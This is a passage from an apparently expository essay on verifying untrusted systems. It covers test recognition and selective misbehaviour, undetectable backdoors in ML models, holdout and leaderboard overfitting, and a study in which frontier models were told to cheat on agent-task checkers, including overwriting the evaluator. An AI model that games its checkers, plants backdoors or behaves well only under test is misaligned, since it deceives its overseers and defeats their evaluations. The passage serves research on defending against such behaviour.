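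This was a single run more than a year ago, so it doesn't give a rate for current models. The true rate of recognition could be higher, because a model may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. But a model may also mention being tested during ordinary use, and a system that suspects a test equally often in both settings can't use its suspicions to misbehave selectively. Volkswagen's engineers had to deal with both missed tests, which would have exposed the cheating, and false alarms, which wore out the exhaust system.

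A simple calculation shows how much recognition weakens a random sample. Suppose the system recognises a fraction q of tests and behaves perfectly on those. On other inputs it misbehaves with probability p, and the owner notices whenever it misbehaves on a test. The chance of catching it in c tests is

1 − (1 − p(1 − q))ᶜ.

The results for 300 tests are as follows.

| Share of tests recognised | Misbehaves on 1% of other inputs | Misbehaves on all other inputs |
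|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.1% | 100% |
| 90% | 25.9% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 3.0% | 95.1% |
| 99.9% | 0.3% | 25.9% |

A system that misbehaves at every opportunity must therefore recognise tests almost perfectly to avoid being caught, while one that misbehaves occasionally can be much less accurate. The formula also assumes that the system recognises each test independently. If all the tests share a telltale feature, as the dynamometer tests did, the system may recognise every one, and running more tests won't help.

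The owner can remove the difference between tests and use by checking randomly chosen ordinary outputs after the system has produced them, much as provable data possession checks random blocks of a stored file. But some of those outputs may have done harm before the owner looks at them, and random checks can't be expected to find a failure that has almost never happened.

### One input in a million

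Suppose a system fails on one input in a million and the owner runs 100,000 random tests. The probability that none of them reveals the fault is

(1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905.

The system passes every test about nine times in ten. If inputs arrived only by chance, the owner might accept one failure in a million. But an adversary who knows which input triggers the fault can supply it whenever it is useful. The company's tolerance for its sorting routine weighted lists by how often they would come up, and those weights are irrelevant if an adversary can choose the inputs.

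The adversary can also make the trigger much rarer with no extra effort. If the fault occurs only when 64 particular bits of the input match a secret value, a random input triggers it about once in 1.8 × 10¹⁹ attempts. An owner who ran a billion tests a second for ten years would have less than a 2% chance of finding it.

Cryptographers know this problem from subverted encryption software. A program can encrypt every message correctly until it receives one containing a particular string, and then leak its key in the output. Random test messages won't contain the string. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues credit Young and Yung with formalising backdoors in cryptographic algorithms in 1997.

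An owner who suspects a trigger in ordinary software can read the code and may find where it compares the input with the secret value. A trained model is a large set of numbers that nobody can read this way, so Goldwasser and colleagues asked whether any examination could reveal a backdoor.

### What "undetectable" means

Their example is a bank that hires an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The bank tests the model on held-out applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it change a few insignificant digits of any application so that the model approves it. The company then sells this service to applicants.

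An honest training procedure produces a classifier h, which returns 1 or −1. The adversary's procedure produces another classifier h′ and a backdoor key. Given the key and any input x, the adversary can efficiently find a nearby input x′ for which h′(x′) = −h′(x).

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell h′ from h with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size, and an advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than one over any such power. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if this holds when the examiner can only submit inputs and see the results, and white-box undetectable if it holds even when the examiner also has the complete model, including its weights.

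Goldwasser and colleagues prove a separate theorem for each kind. Their black-box theorem covers every training procedure and assumes only that one-way functions exist, as most of cryptography does. It uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can verify. The adversary builds the verification step into the model. If the insignificant digits of an application are a valid signature of the rest, the model returns the verdict the adversary chose. Someone who inspects the weights may notice the verification step, but without the secret key they can't find an application that triggers it. Seeing other people's doctored applications doesn't help them find a new one.

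The white-box theorem covers random Fourier features, a method that trains a network with one hidden layer. The honest procedure draws that layer's weights at random and trains only the output layer. The adversary draws the weights from a slightly different distribution that hides a secret direction. Adding the secret to any input flips the sign of every feature, which reverses the verdict. Distinguishing the two distributions is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Nobody knows how to solve these problems efficiently, even with a quantum computer, and some of the newer encryption standards rely on them. The theorem holds even if the examiner has the training data. But this backdoor is easy to copy, because anyone who sees an original input and its doctored version can subtract one from the other to get the secret.

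The adversary in the white-box construction runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, so a client who verifies every training step would still miss the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply the random numbers or help generate them.

### What the theorems leave open

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. Their theorems prove this for the classifiers they construct, but don't show that every backdoor is undetectable or that any model in use has one. The theorems concern an adversary who deliberately trains the model to contain a backdoor, and don't address how often ordinary training produces rare faults. The white-box proofs cover only networks with one hidden layer. The researchers call this result a proof of concept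 and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, note that the white-box construction based on lattices is undetectable but gives the adversary no real advantage. An outsider without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well.

Their own construction works for deep networks and gives the adversary a provable advantage. The adversary knows a secret vector that, when added to any input, changes the input substantially but leaves the output almost the same. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can efficiently find two such different inputs whose outputs are anywhere near as close. The honest and backdoored models are also statistically close, which limits how well even an examiner with unlimited computing power can tell them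 apart. Such an examiner could find a suitable vector by exhaustive search, but these vectors also exist for honestly trained models of this kind, so finding one wouldn't prove that anyone had planted it.

The result applies only if the first layer compresses its input with fixed random weights, the remaining layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs are whole numbers from a limited range. Bogdanov and colleagues argue that each condition has precedents in machine learning, but the theorem doesn't cover large language models as developers usually build them.

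An adversary who can only contribute training examples has much less power than one who runs the training. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers an adversary who picks a secret rule for which inputs are triggers, labels examples by that rule and adds them to the training data. If training makes the model follow the rule on new inputs, the training procedure has learned the rule from the labelled examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same procedure, so the adversary cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

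Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the adversary's success and the defender's reconstruction of the rule improved together. When the rule was as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance. The argument covers adversaries who influence training only through the labels. A defender can't use it to determine whether a backdoor exists, and it requires labelled examples of triggers, which the defender may not have until after an attack.

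### Checking every output

An owner who can check outputs as a system produces them doesn't need to know whether the system has a backdoor. Suppose the contractor's sorting routine works on every list except those containing a secret sequence of numbers, and the company applies the order test and the same-elements test to every output. When someone submits a list with the secret sequence, the routine returns a wrong answer, which the company rejects. The contractor gains nothing by making the routine work correctly until the acceptance tests are over, because the company checks every later answer too.

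Blum and Kannan's program checkers offer the same protection for problems whose answers are harder to verify. Their soundness error, the chance of accepting a wrong answer, applies to each answer separately, so an adversary with unlimited attempts would eventually get one through. The owner can prevent this by withdrawing the program after the first rejection, provided the checker never rejects a correct program. The adversary then has to succeed with the first wrong answer, so if the soundness error is one in a million, that is the adversary's total chance of success, however long the program stays in use.

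The owner must run their own check before acting on the output. Regulators required Volkswagen's cars to carry a diagnostic system that could monitor the emission controls continuously, but Volkswagen supplied that system. An independent road study, not the diagnostic system, revealed the excess emissions.

Even a perfect check can only reject a bad answer, so an adversary who knows which inputs make the system fail can still leave the owner without a correct answer when one is needed.

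### Recovering the right answer

For some functions, the owner can get the right answer from a program that is wrong on the very input in question. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld developed this technique, called self-correction, and Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, summarises it. Suppose f is a linear function modulo some number n, so that f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b), and P is a program that computes f correctly on at least 99% of inputs. To find f(x), the owner draws a random number r between 0 and n − 1 and computes

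P(x + r) − P(r).

If both calls return correct answers, the result is f(x + r) − f(r) = f(x).

For example, let f(x) = 7x modulo 101. An adversary supplies a program that is correct everywhere except at 20, where it returns 0 instead of 39. The owner needs f(20) and draws r = 50 at random. The program returns 86 for 20 + 50 = 70 and 47 for 50, so the owner gets f(20) = 86 − 47 = 39 without submitting 20 to the program.

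The method fails here only if r is 0 or 20, because one of the two calls is then the trigger itself. In general, r is equally likely to be any number, and so is x + r, whatever x the adversary has chosen. Each call therefore has at most a 1% chance of hitting a wrong answer, and the result is wrong at most 2% of the time. If the owner repeats this 11 times with fresh random numbers and takes the majority answer, at least six runs must fail to produce an error. The probability of that is at most

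Σ C(11, k) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98¹¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 6 to 11,

or about 3 in 100 million.

A random sample can show that a program P is wrong on at most 1% of inputs, and self-correction turns this into a guarantee for every input, including one chosen by an adversary. The owner doesn't need stored answers for the sample, because a self-tester can draw random numbers a and b and check that P(a + b) = P(a) + P(b). If this nearly always holds, P agrees with some linear function on nearly all inputs. To confirm that the function is 7x and not 8x, the owner can use self-correction to find its value at 1.

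Self-correction also prevents a program from recognising tests by their inputs, because each input it receives is random, both in testing and in use. This works only if the program bases each answer on the current input alone. A program that remembers earlier inputs can subtract r from x + r to recover x, and then return a wrong value whenever x is the trigger. A program with access to a clock could answer correctly for a year and then start giving wrong answers. The owner has to isolate the program from such information or keep testing it while it is in use.

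The technique works for functions that are random self-reducible, which means that their value at any input can be worked out from their values at a few inputs that are each random on their own. One example is modular exponentiation with a fixed base, where the owner divides two powers instead of subtracting two values. *Self-Testing/Correcting for Polynomials and for Approximate Functions* (1991) extended the technique to polynomials. For a polynomial of degree 2 modulo a prime greater than 3,

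f(x) = 3f(x + r) − 3f(x + 2r) + f(x + 3r).

Each of the three inputs is uniformly random, so if the program is wrong on 1% of inputs, the result computed from its three answers is wrong at most 3% of the time. Higher degrees need more calls, so the error bound grows. Most programs compute functions with no known structure of this kind. For instance, nobody knows a formula that calculates one applicant's creditworthiness from that of a few randomly chosen people.

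### Self-correction for learned models

Learned models rarely compute an exact function, and their inputs often don't wrap around as numbers modulo 101 do. If a model accepts incomes from 0 to 100,000, adding a random offset of 50,000 to an income of 90,000 gives an input outside that range. Even when the sum stays in range, its distribution depends on the original income, so an adversary can choose an income that makes the bad inputs more likely.

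Averaging the model's answers over small random changes to the input can defeat a backdoor if the noise is larger than the change that triggers it. The 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors proposes a version of this defence but warns that an adversary who knows the amount of noise can design the backdoor to withstand it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, note that an adversary with a particular target can also corrupt every input near it. Their methods therefore test the model on inputs drawn at random from the whole range.

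For functions that are close to linear, one method picks two random points that lie on a straight line with the target input x, so that each point, taken alone, is uniformly distributed over the range. It runs the model on both points, draws a line through the two answers and reads off the value at x. It repeats this several times and takes the median. The number of calls to the model doesn't grow with the number of input variables, and the method needs no new data.

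The method magnifies small errors, because with many variables the random points tend to lie far from x. For the final answer to be within δ of the right value with n variables, the model must be within δ/(20n) on most inputs. With 100 variables and a tolerance of 1,000 dollars, that means within 50 cents. The adversary can still choose where in the permitted range the final answer falls. An improved version removes any systematic bias and magnifies errors less, provided the noise in the real data is harmless. Another version handles polynomials but magnifies errors much more as the degree rises.

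Goldwasser and colleagues can rebuild the whole model for some functions of yes/no inputs. These functions, which include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few of their inputs, are sums of a few large terms. Each term depends on whether the number of "yes" values among certain inputs is odd or even. An adversary can't hide a large term without making the model noticeably less accurate, so the method uses the suspect model to find the large terms. It then estimates their sizes from fresh data, so that the final model doesn't depend on the adversary's choices.

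All these methods work without inspecting the model's weights, even if the backdoor is undetectable. The owner can check the model's average accuracy on a random sample, but must assume that the real relationship between inputs and answers is close to one of these simple functions. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that self-correction could protect real models, and they have no general account of which relationships would allow it.

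## What repeated verdicts reveal about hidden tests

The game in the first section ends after one verdict. In practice a rejected submitter often tries again, and owners reuse hidden tests because new ones cost money. Each verdict gives the submitter some information about the tests, so a hidden test set becomes less effective as it is reused.

Suppose the owner draws a test set once, and any wrong submission chosen before the draw passes with probability at most δ. The adversary may make up to k submissions, sees only "accept" or "reject" each time, and stops at the first acceptance.

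The adversary can react to earlier verdicts, but as long as the game continues, they have all been "reject". The adversary can therefore decide before the draw what to submit first, what to submit if that fails, and so on. This produces a fixed list of k submissions. Each wrong one passes with probability at most δ, and the chance that at least one passes is no more than the sum of the separate chances:

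Pr[a wrong submission passes] ≤ kδ.

A thief guessing the four-digit PIN of a stolen bank card has a 1 in 10,000 chance with one guess and a 3 in 10,000 chance with three different guesses. With δ = 2⁻²⁰, as in Freivalds's check with 20 vectors, the probability that at least one of a thousand tries succeeds is at most about 0.1%. For a million tries, the bound is about 95%, which is too weak to be useful.

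### Feedback on each test

More detailed feedback lets the adversary learn the hidden answers in far fewer tries. Suppose the test has 20 true-or-false questions, and the adversary has no idea of the answers but must get them all right to pass. Any fixed list of answers passes with probability 2⁻²⁰. But if the checker marks each question separately, the adversary can correct the wrong answers and pass on the second try. If the checker gives only the total mark, the adversary can change one answer at a time, see whether the mark goes up or down, and pass by the 21st try.

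The adversary now needs a different next submission for each report the checker might return. If there are N possible feedback histories before a given submission, the plan includes up to N candidates for it, and the probability that a wrong one passes is at most

Nδ.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proves this bound in a general form. If each report can take r values, N is at most r to the power of the number of earlier submissions. Marking 20 questions separately allows 2²⁰ different reports, so Nδ is already 1 at the second submission. Reporting only the total mark allows 21, and the bound passes 1 at the sixth submission. When each verdict is one bit and testing stops at the first acceptance, only one history leads to each new submission, so the total grows only as kδ.

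### Verdicts that gave away a secret

*Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* (Bleichenbacher, 1998) showed that one-bit verdicts can reveal an encrypted message. Its main example was SSL 3.0, a protocol for securing internet connections. A server decrypted each incoming message and returned an error if the result didn't have the right format. An attacker who had recorded someone else's message could send the server altered versions of it, each containing a known multiple of the original. Every version the server accepted narrowed the range of numbers in which the original could lie.

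Recovering a message typically took about a million altered versions. Bleichenbacher estimated that the attacker uses nearly all of these to find the first three that pass. The attacker then knows enough to choose versions that are much more likely to pass, and needs about 11,000 more.

Adding a second check doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the server also verifies a signature that the attacker can't forge, so it rejects every altered message. If it returns different errors for a bad format and a bad signature, the attacker can still tell whether the format was valid, which is the information the attack requires. Even if the errors are identical, the server may take longer to reply when the format is valid, because it then checks the signature, so the owner has to count response time as part of what a verdict reveals.

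Verifiable computation has a similar weakness. *Non-Interactive Verifiable Computing* (Gennaro, Gentry and Parno, 2009) describes a scheme in which a client pays a worker to compute the same function on many inputs. The worker returns each result with a proof that takes much less effort to check than the computation itself. The client first does a one-time set-up, which takes about as long as computing the function once and produces a secret for checking every later proof.

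The guarantee holds only if the worker doesn't learn the verdicts. A worker who learns them can send doctored proofs and use the client's reactions to work out the secret. A client who complains about a bad result therefore has to repeat the set-up or risk accepting false results later. Cryptographers call this the rejection problem. *Delegation of Computation without Rejection Problem from Designated Verifier CS-Proofs* (Goldwasser, Lin and Rubinstein, 2011) constructs schemes that avoid it. *How to Delegate and Verify in Public* pursues schemes in which anyone can check the proof. The worker can then compute the verdict alone, so it learns nothing new from the client's reaction.

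### The reusable holdout

Machine learning researchers estimate a model's accuracy using a holdout set, examples that they keep out of training. The estimate is reliable if they use the set once, but if they go back to it while developing the model, their choices begin to fit chance features of those particular examples.

Dwork and colleagues demonstrated this with data that contained nothing to learn. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by a coin flip. A simulated analyst kept the attributes correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 with the strongest training correlations into a classifier. No classifier can be expected to exceed 50% accuracy on new data of this kind, but this one scored over 63% on the holdout set. Each attribute happened to match the holdout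 labels slightly better than chance, and combining 500 of them produced a much larger effect.

Their remedy, Thresholdout, stands between the analyst and the holdout set. The analyst submits a quantity to estimate, such as a classifier's accuracy, and Thresholdout works as follows:

1. It computes the quantity on the training set, which the analyst can see, and on the holdout set.
2. If the two values differ by less than a threshold, which includes some random noise, it returns the training value.
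3. Otherwise it returns the holdout value with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget B.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

As long as the analyst isn't overfitting, they learn from each reply only that the two values are close. The noise provides differential privacy, which means that replacing any one holdout example barely changes the probability of any reply. The analyst can therefore learn about the population but very little about features peculiar to this sample.

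Suppose the analyst asks m questions and fewer than B of them concern quantities that overfit the training set. For every answer to be within τ of the truth with probability 1 − β, it is enough to have a number of holdout examples proportional to

(ln(m/β)/τ²) × min{B, √(B ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}.

The bound depends on the number of questions only through logarithms, so that number can be exponentially large in the size of the holdout set, but the number of questions that overfit is more limited. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the method can handle only quadratically many bad hypotheses. The theorem holds even for an analyst who chooses every question in order to cheat, but such an analyst can use up the budget for overfitting questions and leave everyone else without answers.

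In the experiment, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting and reported accuracy to within its threshold of four percentage points. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the attributes slightly informative, the analyst still found a good classifier. However, the threshold and noise in these runs were smaller than the proof requires.

### The Ladder

A competition leaderboard has an easier task than Thresholdout, because it has to give an accurate score only for the best submission so far. On Kaggle, which hosts machine learning competitions, participants see the test examples and submit a list of predicted labels. The site scores the list on part of the hidden labels and publishes the result. It uses the remaining labels for a final ranking after the competition ends.

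Blum and Hardt (2015) show in *The Ladder* how a participant can exploit published scores without learning anything about the task. The participant submits random lists of labels, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote of the kept lists for each label. With 4,000 hidden labels, the kept lists average about 50.6% correct. A thousand submissions leave about 500 lists, whose majority vote scores about 61% on the hidden labels but no better than chance on new examples. In general, k submissions against n hidden labels can inflate the score by an amount proportional to √(k/n).

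The Ladder compares each submission with the best published score. If the new one is better by more than a fixed step, it publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise it repeats the old one. With a step of one percentage point, the published score can improve only about 100 times. To reconstruct all the feedback, it is enough to know which submissions set records and what they scored. For a fixed step, the number of possible histories therefore grows as a power of k, not exponentially. With a suitable step, the error in the best score is, with high probability, at most proportional to

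(log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

No leaderboard can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than √(log k / n), even if participants choose all their submissions in advance.

Blum and Hardt tested the attack on 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the leaderboard. The score reported by Kaggle's method improved steadily with the number of submissions, although the final list was no better than chance on the other 8,000 labels. The Ladder's error stayed within what they would expect from picking the best of k random lists, even after they adapted the attack to it. They used a version of the Ladder that sets its step size with a significance test, and the error bound doesn't strictly cover that version.

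Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality. The Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle, and the differences weren't statistically significant. However, little overfitting had occurred in that competition. They suggest that people who respond only to clear improvements over the previous best are in effect running the Ladder themselves.

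### Leaderboards in ordinary use

Other evidence on ordinary reuse is also fairly reassuring. When researchers built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections that the field had used for years, accuracy fell by 3–15% on the first and 11–14% on the second. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes these drops largely to differences between the old and new images, not to overfitting. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) adds that models mostly kept their relative progress on the new images, and that a study of over a hundred Kaggle competitions found little severe overfitting. These results come from developers who wanted better models, so they are weak evidence about someone who wants only a better score.

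Allouah and Duchi also doubt that the reassurance extends to benchmarks that report a separate score for each task. The Ladder reveals little because its published score changes only when a submission sets a new overall record. If users can weight the tasks as they like, many more submissions can be the best under some weighting, and each can produce new feedback. For a fixed number of tasks, the test set still needs to grow only with log k. Once the number of tasks is proportional to log k, the test set must grow with √k in the worst case. For a million submissions, the natural logarithm of k is about 14 and √k is 1,000, although the required test set sizes also depend on constants.

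They attacked four language-model benchmarks using archived results, so they didn't have to run any models. Each submission was a router that used a random rule to send each question to one of two existing models. They combined the promising routers by majority vote, much like Blum and Hardt's attack. A trial produced a false winner if the final router ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones.

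Attacks produced a false winner in 95.2% of trials when the leaderboard published task scores for every router that no earlier submission had matched or beaten on all tasks. When it published only new overall records, the average rate was 48.5%, ranging from 0.8% on one benchmark to 76% on another. Unlike the Ladder, this leaderboard published even tiny improvements. On one benchmark, requiring an improvement of more than half a percentage point reduced the rate to 8.4% with overall scores and 66.8% with task scores. The attacks used 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development produces false winners.

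A top score can also be too high even when nobody has used any feedback. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified. With only 500 tasks, the highest-scoring entry was probably lucky as well as good. They estimate that luck added 0.9 percentage points to the top score. Seven of the 13 increases in the record in 2025 were smaller than that. Keeping the tasks private wouldn't remove this error, because it comes from picking the maximum of many noisy scores.

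### Millions of verdicts in training

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards involves far more verdicts than a competition. If a model makes 16 attempts at each of 10,000 problems and goes through the set ten times, the checker returns 1.6 million verdicts. Training doesn't stop at the first acceptance, and any verdict can affect the model's weights. The verdicts can form up to 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ different sequences, so Nδ is useless for any realistic δ.

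The guarantee then no longer holds, but the model hasn't necessarily learned the tests. The bound allows for an adversary that makes the best possible use of every bit of feedback, and training uses feedback much less efficiently. In the experiment with leaky Python tests, for instance, the share of rewards going to wrong programs didn't grow.

Lucky guesses are a more ordinary problem. Suppose a programming task has a yes-or-no output and the checker uses three hidden inputs. A program that guesses passes with probability 1/8, so if a model submits eight independent guesses, at least one passes about 66% of the time. If the tests never change, a program that passed by luck will pass whenever the model produces it again, and training will keep rewarding it. The same program would fail seven times out of eight if the checker drew new inputs each time.

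A high reward on reused tests is therefore weak evidence that the model can do the task. For a better estimate, the owner needs tests that were never used in training. Those tests also become less reliable if the owner uses them to choose among many versions of the model.

### The cost of each remedy

An owner can draw fresh instances for every submission. This takes almost no effort when a program can generate them, as with lists to sort or Freivalds's vectors. It is harder with the sentinels in a stored file, which work only once and take up space, and much harder with exam questions that people have to write. In Gennaro and colleagues' scheme, a fresh secret requires repeating the full set-up.

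When each try is checked on fresh instances, even detailed feedback about earlier draws doesn't help the adversary, but the number of tries still matters. With δ = 2⁻²⁰, the probability that at least one of a million independent tries succeeds can be as high as 61%. If tests take little compute, the owner can lower this probability by adding more. Using 40 vectors instead of 20 in Freivalds's check brings the bound for a million tries below one in a million.

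Coarser verdicts have almost no downside for the owner, but they deprive honest submitters of information that would help them correct their mistakes. In training, a model that passes 19 of 20 tests gets the same reward as one that passes none, so partial progress goes unrewarded.

A limit on tries is also easy to impose, provided the owner can tell who is submitting. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that with the Ladder, the number of test examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Blum and Hardt describe a version that doesn't depend on identifying people because it uses one Ladder for each rank instead of each team. Limits are of little use during training because the model needs many verdicts to learn.

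Added noise requires a larger test set. The table uses the constants in Dwork and colleagues' theorem to calculate the size needed to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that every answer is within ten percentage points of the truth, given fewer than ten overfitting questions. For comparison, it also gives the total number of examples needed if each question gets its own fresh set.

| Questions | Fresh set for each question | One reusable set with noise |
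|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 530,000 | 17 million |
| 1,000,000 | 875 million | 28 million |

By these figures, the reusable set is worthwhile only for a very large number of questions. The constants are pessimistic, and Dwork and colleagues don't intend them for direct use, so in practice the set may be worthwhile for far fewer. Noise is also better suited to estimating accuracy than to deciding whether to accept a single piece of work, where the noise itself could cause a false acceptance.

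None of these remedies repairs a flaw in the scheme itself, for which δ is 1 from the first try. Suppose a checker for sorting routines tests only the order of the output, and one attempt in 10,000 returns an empty list. Even at that rate, the checker will reward the mistake about a hundred times in a million verdicts on fresh lists, and each reward makes the model more likely to repeat it. Coarser verdicts or fewer tries may delay the model's discovery of the flaw, but the owner still has to add a test that the output contains the same elements as the input.

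## How AI output checkers fare against attackers who know them

Many checkers that AI developers rely on have flaws of this kind. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, told three frontier models to cheat on 1,860 agent tasks, in which a model does a job by running commands on a computer. Although the models couldn't see the checkers' code, they got full marks on 409 tasks (22%) without doing the work. They did the same on 47 of the 89 tasks in Terminal Bench 2.0, which developers widely use to compare frontier models. Some tasks had several unrelated flaws, so fixing one still left others to exploit.

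Zeng and colleagues then tried to repair such checkers automatically and measured how well the results withstood attackers who had read them.

### Attack and repair

The main experiment used 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, such as fixing a bug in an astronomy library or writing a program that classifies images. Each task's checker runs a set of test scripts. Originally it ran in the agent's own workspace. Zeng and colleagues first moved it to a separate sandbox, an isolated environment that the agent can't change, and copied in only the files on a list of expected outputs. They then ran up to 15 rounds of attack and repair:

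1. GPT-5.6-Luna, a relatively weak model, reads the checker and gets three attempts to pass without doing the task.
2. If it succeeds, Luna repairs the checker or shortens the list of files that the sandbox accepts.
3. A reviewer confirms that the repair hasn't weakened the tests or changed the task. Every stored honest solution must still pass, and a fresh copy of the model must solve the task honestly without seeing the checker.
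4. The next round attacks the repaired version.

The aim is to use today's models to prepare checkers for stronger models. Letting Luna read the code partly makes up for its weakness. SWE-ABS also strengthened tests by looking for wrong work that passed them, but this loop keeps attacking its own repairs.

Testing repairs on honest solutions keeps the loop from blocking cheats simply by rejecting nearly everything. With one repair to the image classifier task, all 11 stored solutions passed, but a fresh solution failed because it needed a file no longer on the list. The loop rejected the repair and added the file back. When Zeng and colleagues removed all the safeguards in step 3, only 71.2% of Claude Opus 5's honest attempts passed, compared with 91.2% with the safeguards and 93.1% with the original checkers.

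Three stronger models then attacked the checkers, with three attempts per task in each condition. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Attacker | Reads the checker? | Original | Isolated | Isolated and repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | No | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Yes | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | No | 43.5% | 19.9% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | Yes | 82.4% | 89.9% | 49.3% |
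| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 23.2% | 19.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 83.3% | 78.4% | 40.2% |

Most of the improvement against informed attackers came early. Opus 5's success rate fell from 96.1% to 76.8% in the first two rounds, then to 67.0% after ten and 63.1% after fifteen. The whole process cost about $1.45 per task in recorded model fees. A single repair based on up to 15 successful attacks did worse, leaving the rate at 83.3% when the repair had to pass the safeguards for honest work. The two procedures used different amounts of computation, so the comparison isn't exact.

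Opus 5's success varied sharply by task. It beat the repaired checker at least once on 73 of the 102 tasks (71.6%), succeeding in about 88% of its attempts on those tasks, and failed all three attempts on each of the other 29. The overall success rate of 63.1% is therefore an average across tasks, not a soundness error. If the successful cheats are repeatable, as they should be when the tests never change, the soundness error is 1 on at least those 73 tasks.

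The loop stops early and labels the checker "robust" if Luna's attacks fail after at least one successful repair. On one task from another benchmark, Opus 5 beat a checker with this label. Zeng and colleagues accept that the label means only that a limited search found no further successful attack, and that it doesn't guarantee security.

The results have other limits. The set of 102 included only tasks that Luna could both solve and cheat on, so the rates for the original checkers don't show how common flaws are. The attackers were also told to cheat, so the results are weak evidence of how often a model would cheat unprompted, or whether it would cheat only when it thought nobody was testing it. And GPT-5.6-Sol, one of the three attackers, decided which successes counted as cheating. In the separate audit of 1,860 tasks, people reviewed the first 49 tasks on which a language model had confirmed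 a cheat and found no false positives.

### Knowing the method and knowing the tests

The attackers who read the checker received its test scripts, which contain the method. When the inputs are fixed, the scripts also contain the test instances, so on those tasks these attackers were fully informed, in the terms of the first section. Attackers who saw only the task were uninformed. The experiment had no separate condition for an adversary who knows the method but not the instances, so its results don't show how many attacks would have failed if the checker had drawn new inputs after receiving the submission.

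Fresh inputs would probably stop some of the successful submissions. A few relied on answers prepared for known test cases, or on the checker reusing the same input. Others exploited checks that accepted superficial signs of the work, such as a report with no real measurements behind it. Those, like the routine that returned an empty list, would pass whatever the inputs were. An experimenter could tell the two kinds apart by showing attackers a script that generates inputs from a seed, and drawing the seed only after they submit.

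The repair instructions called for reproducible test randomness, which helps an owner investigate a disputed result. The seed doesn't need to be in the script, because an owner who draws it after submission and records it can still rerun the check.

Comparing informed and uninformed attackers shows how much a checker relies on secrecy. Zeng and colleagues also hardened checkers for 53 tasks from KernelBench, which asks for faster programs for graphics processors. Opus 5 and Sol never succeeded without seeing the hardened checkers. When they could read them, Opus 5 succeeded in 81.1% of attempts and Sol in 62.9%. A developer who tested only with uninformed attackers would have thought these checkers almost perfect. The difference was smaller on 155 tasks from SETA, a collection of automatically generated tasks, where Opus 5 succeeded in 35.1% of attempts without seeing the hardened checkers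 and 74.2% after reading them.

### Why isolation comes first

Isolation alone did little against attackers who had read the checker, and Sol's success rate even rose. Repairing the checkers without isolating them also did little. After Zeng and colleagues ran the same repair loop on checkers that still shared the agent's workspace, Opus 5 succeeded in 92.8% of informed attempts, compared with 63.1% when the checkers were isolated. When attackers were given descriptions of eight publicly documented cheats instead of the code, Opus 5 succeeded in 82.0% of attempts against the shared checkers and 5.2% against the isolated ones.

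The reason is that every guarantee so far assumes that the owner's scheme produces the verdict. If a submission can change the checker's code, the tools it runs on or the file where it writes the result, then some wrong submission s has V(s, k) = accept for every key k. The soundness error is then 1, however good the tests are. Drawing the tests secretly or making the adversary commit first doesn't help, because the committed submission can already contain whatever alters the verdict.

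Moving the checker to another machine isn't enough if the owner also copies over files that it depends on. Zeng and colleagues began with a generous list of accepted files and let the loop shorten it. When they kept the list fixed, Opus 5's informed success rate after all the repairs was 86.6%. A checker that has to run a submitted program is also hard to isolate. For KernelBench, they had to move the program's timing to a separate process, and some repairs ran submitted code under an account with few permissions.

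Models can also learn to exploit poor isolation during training. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which a small model, Phi-4-mini, could overwrite the program that evaluated it. It ended up cheating in 99.9% of its attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems. In another experiment in the survey, reinforcement learning alone led only two of eight models to cheat this way.

### Renaming as a key

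A check can have a secret part, or key, even if its owner has no supply of new problems. Helff and colleagues kept the same train puzzles and changed only the names of the trains and cars. This exposed answers that listed the eastbound trains by name instead of giving a rule.

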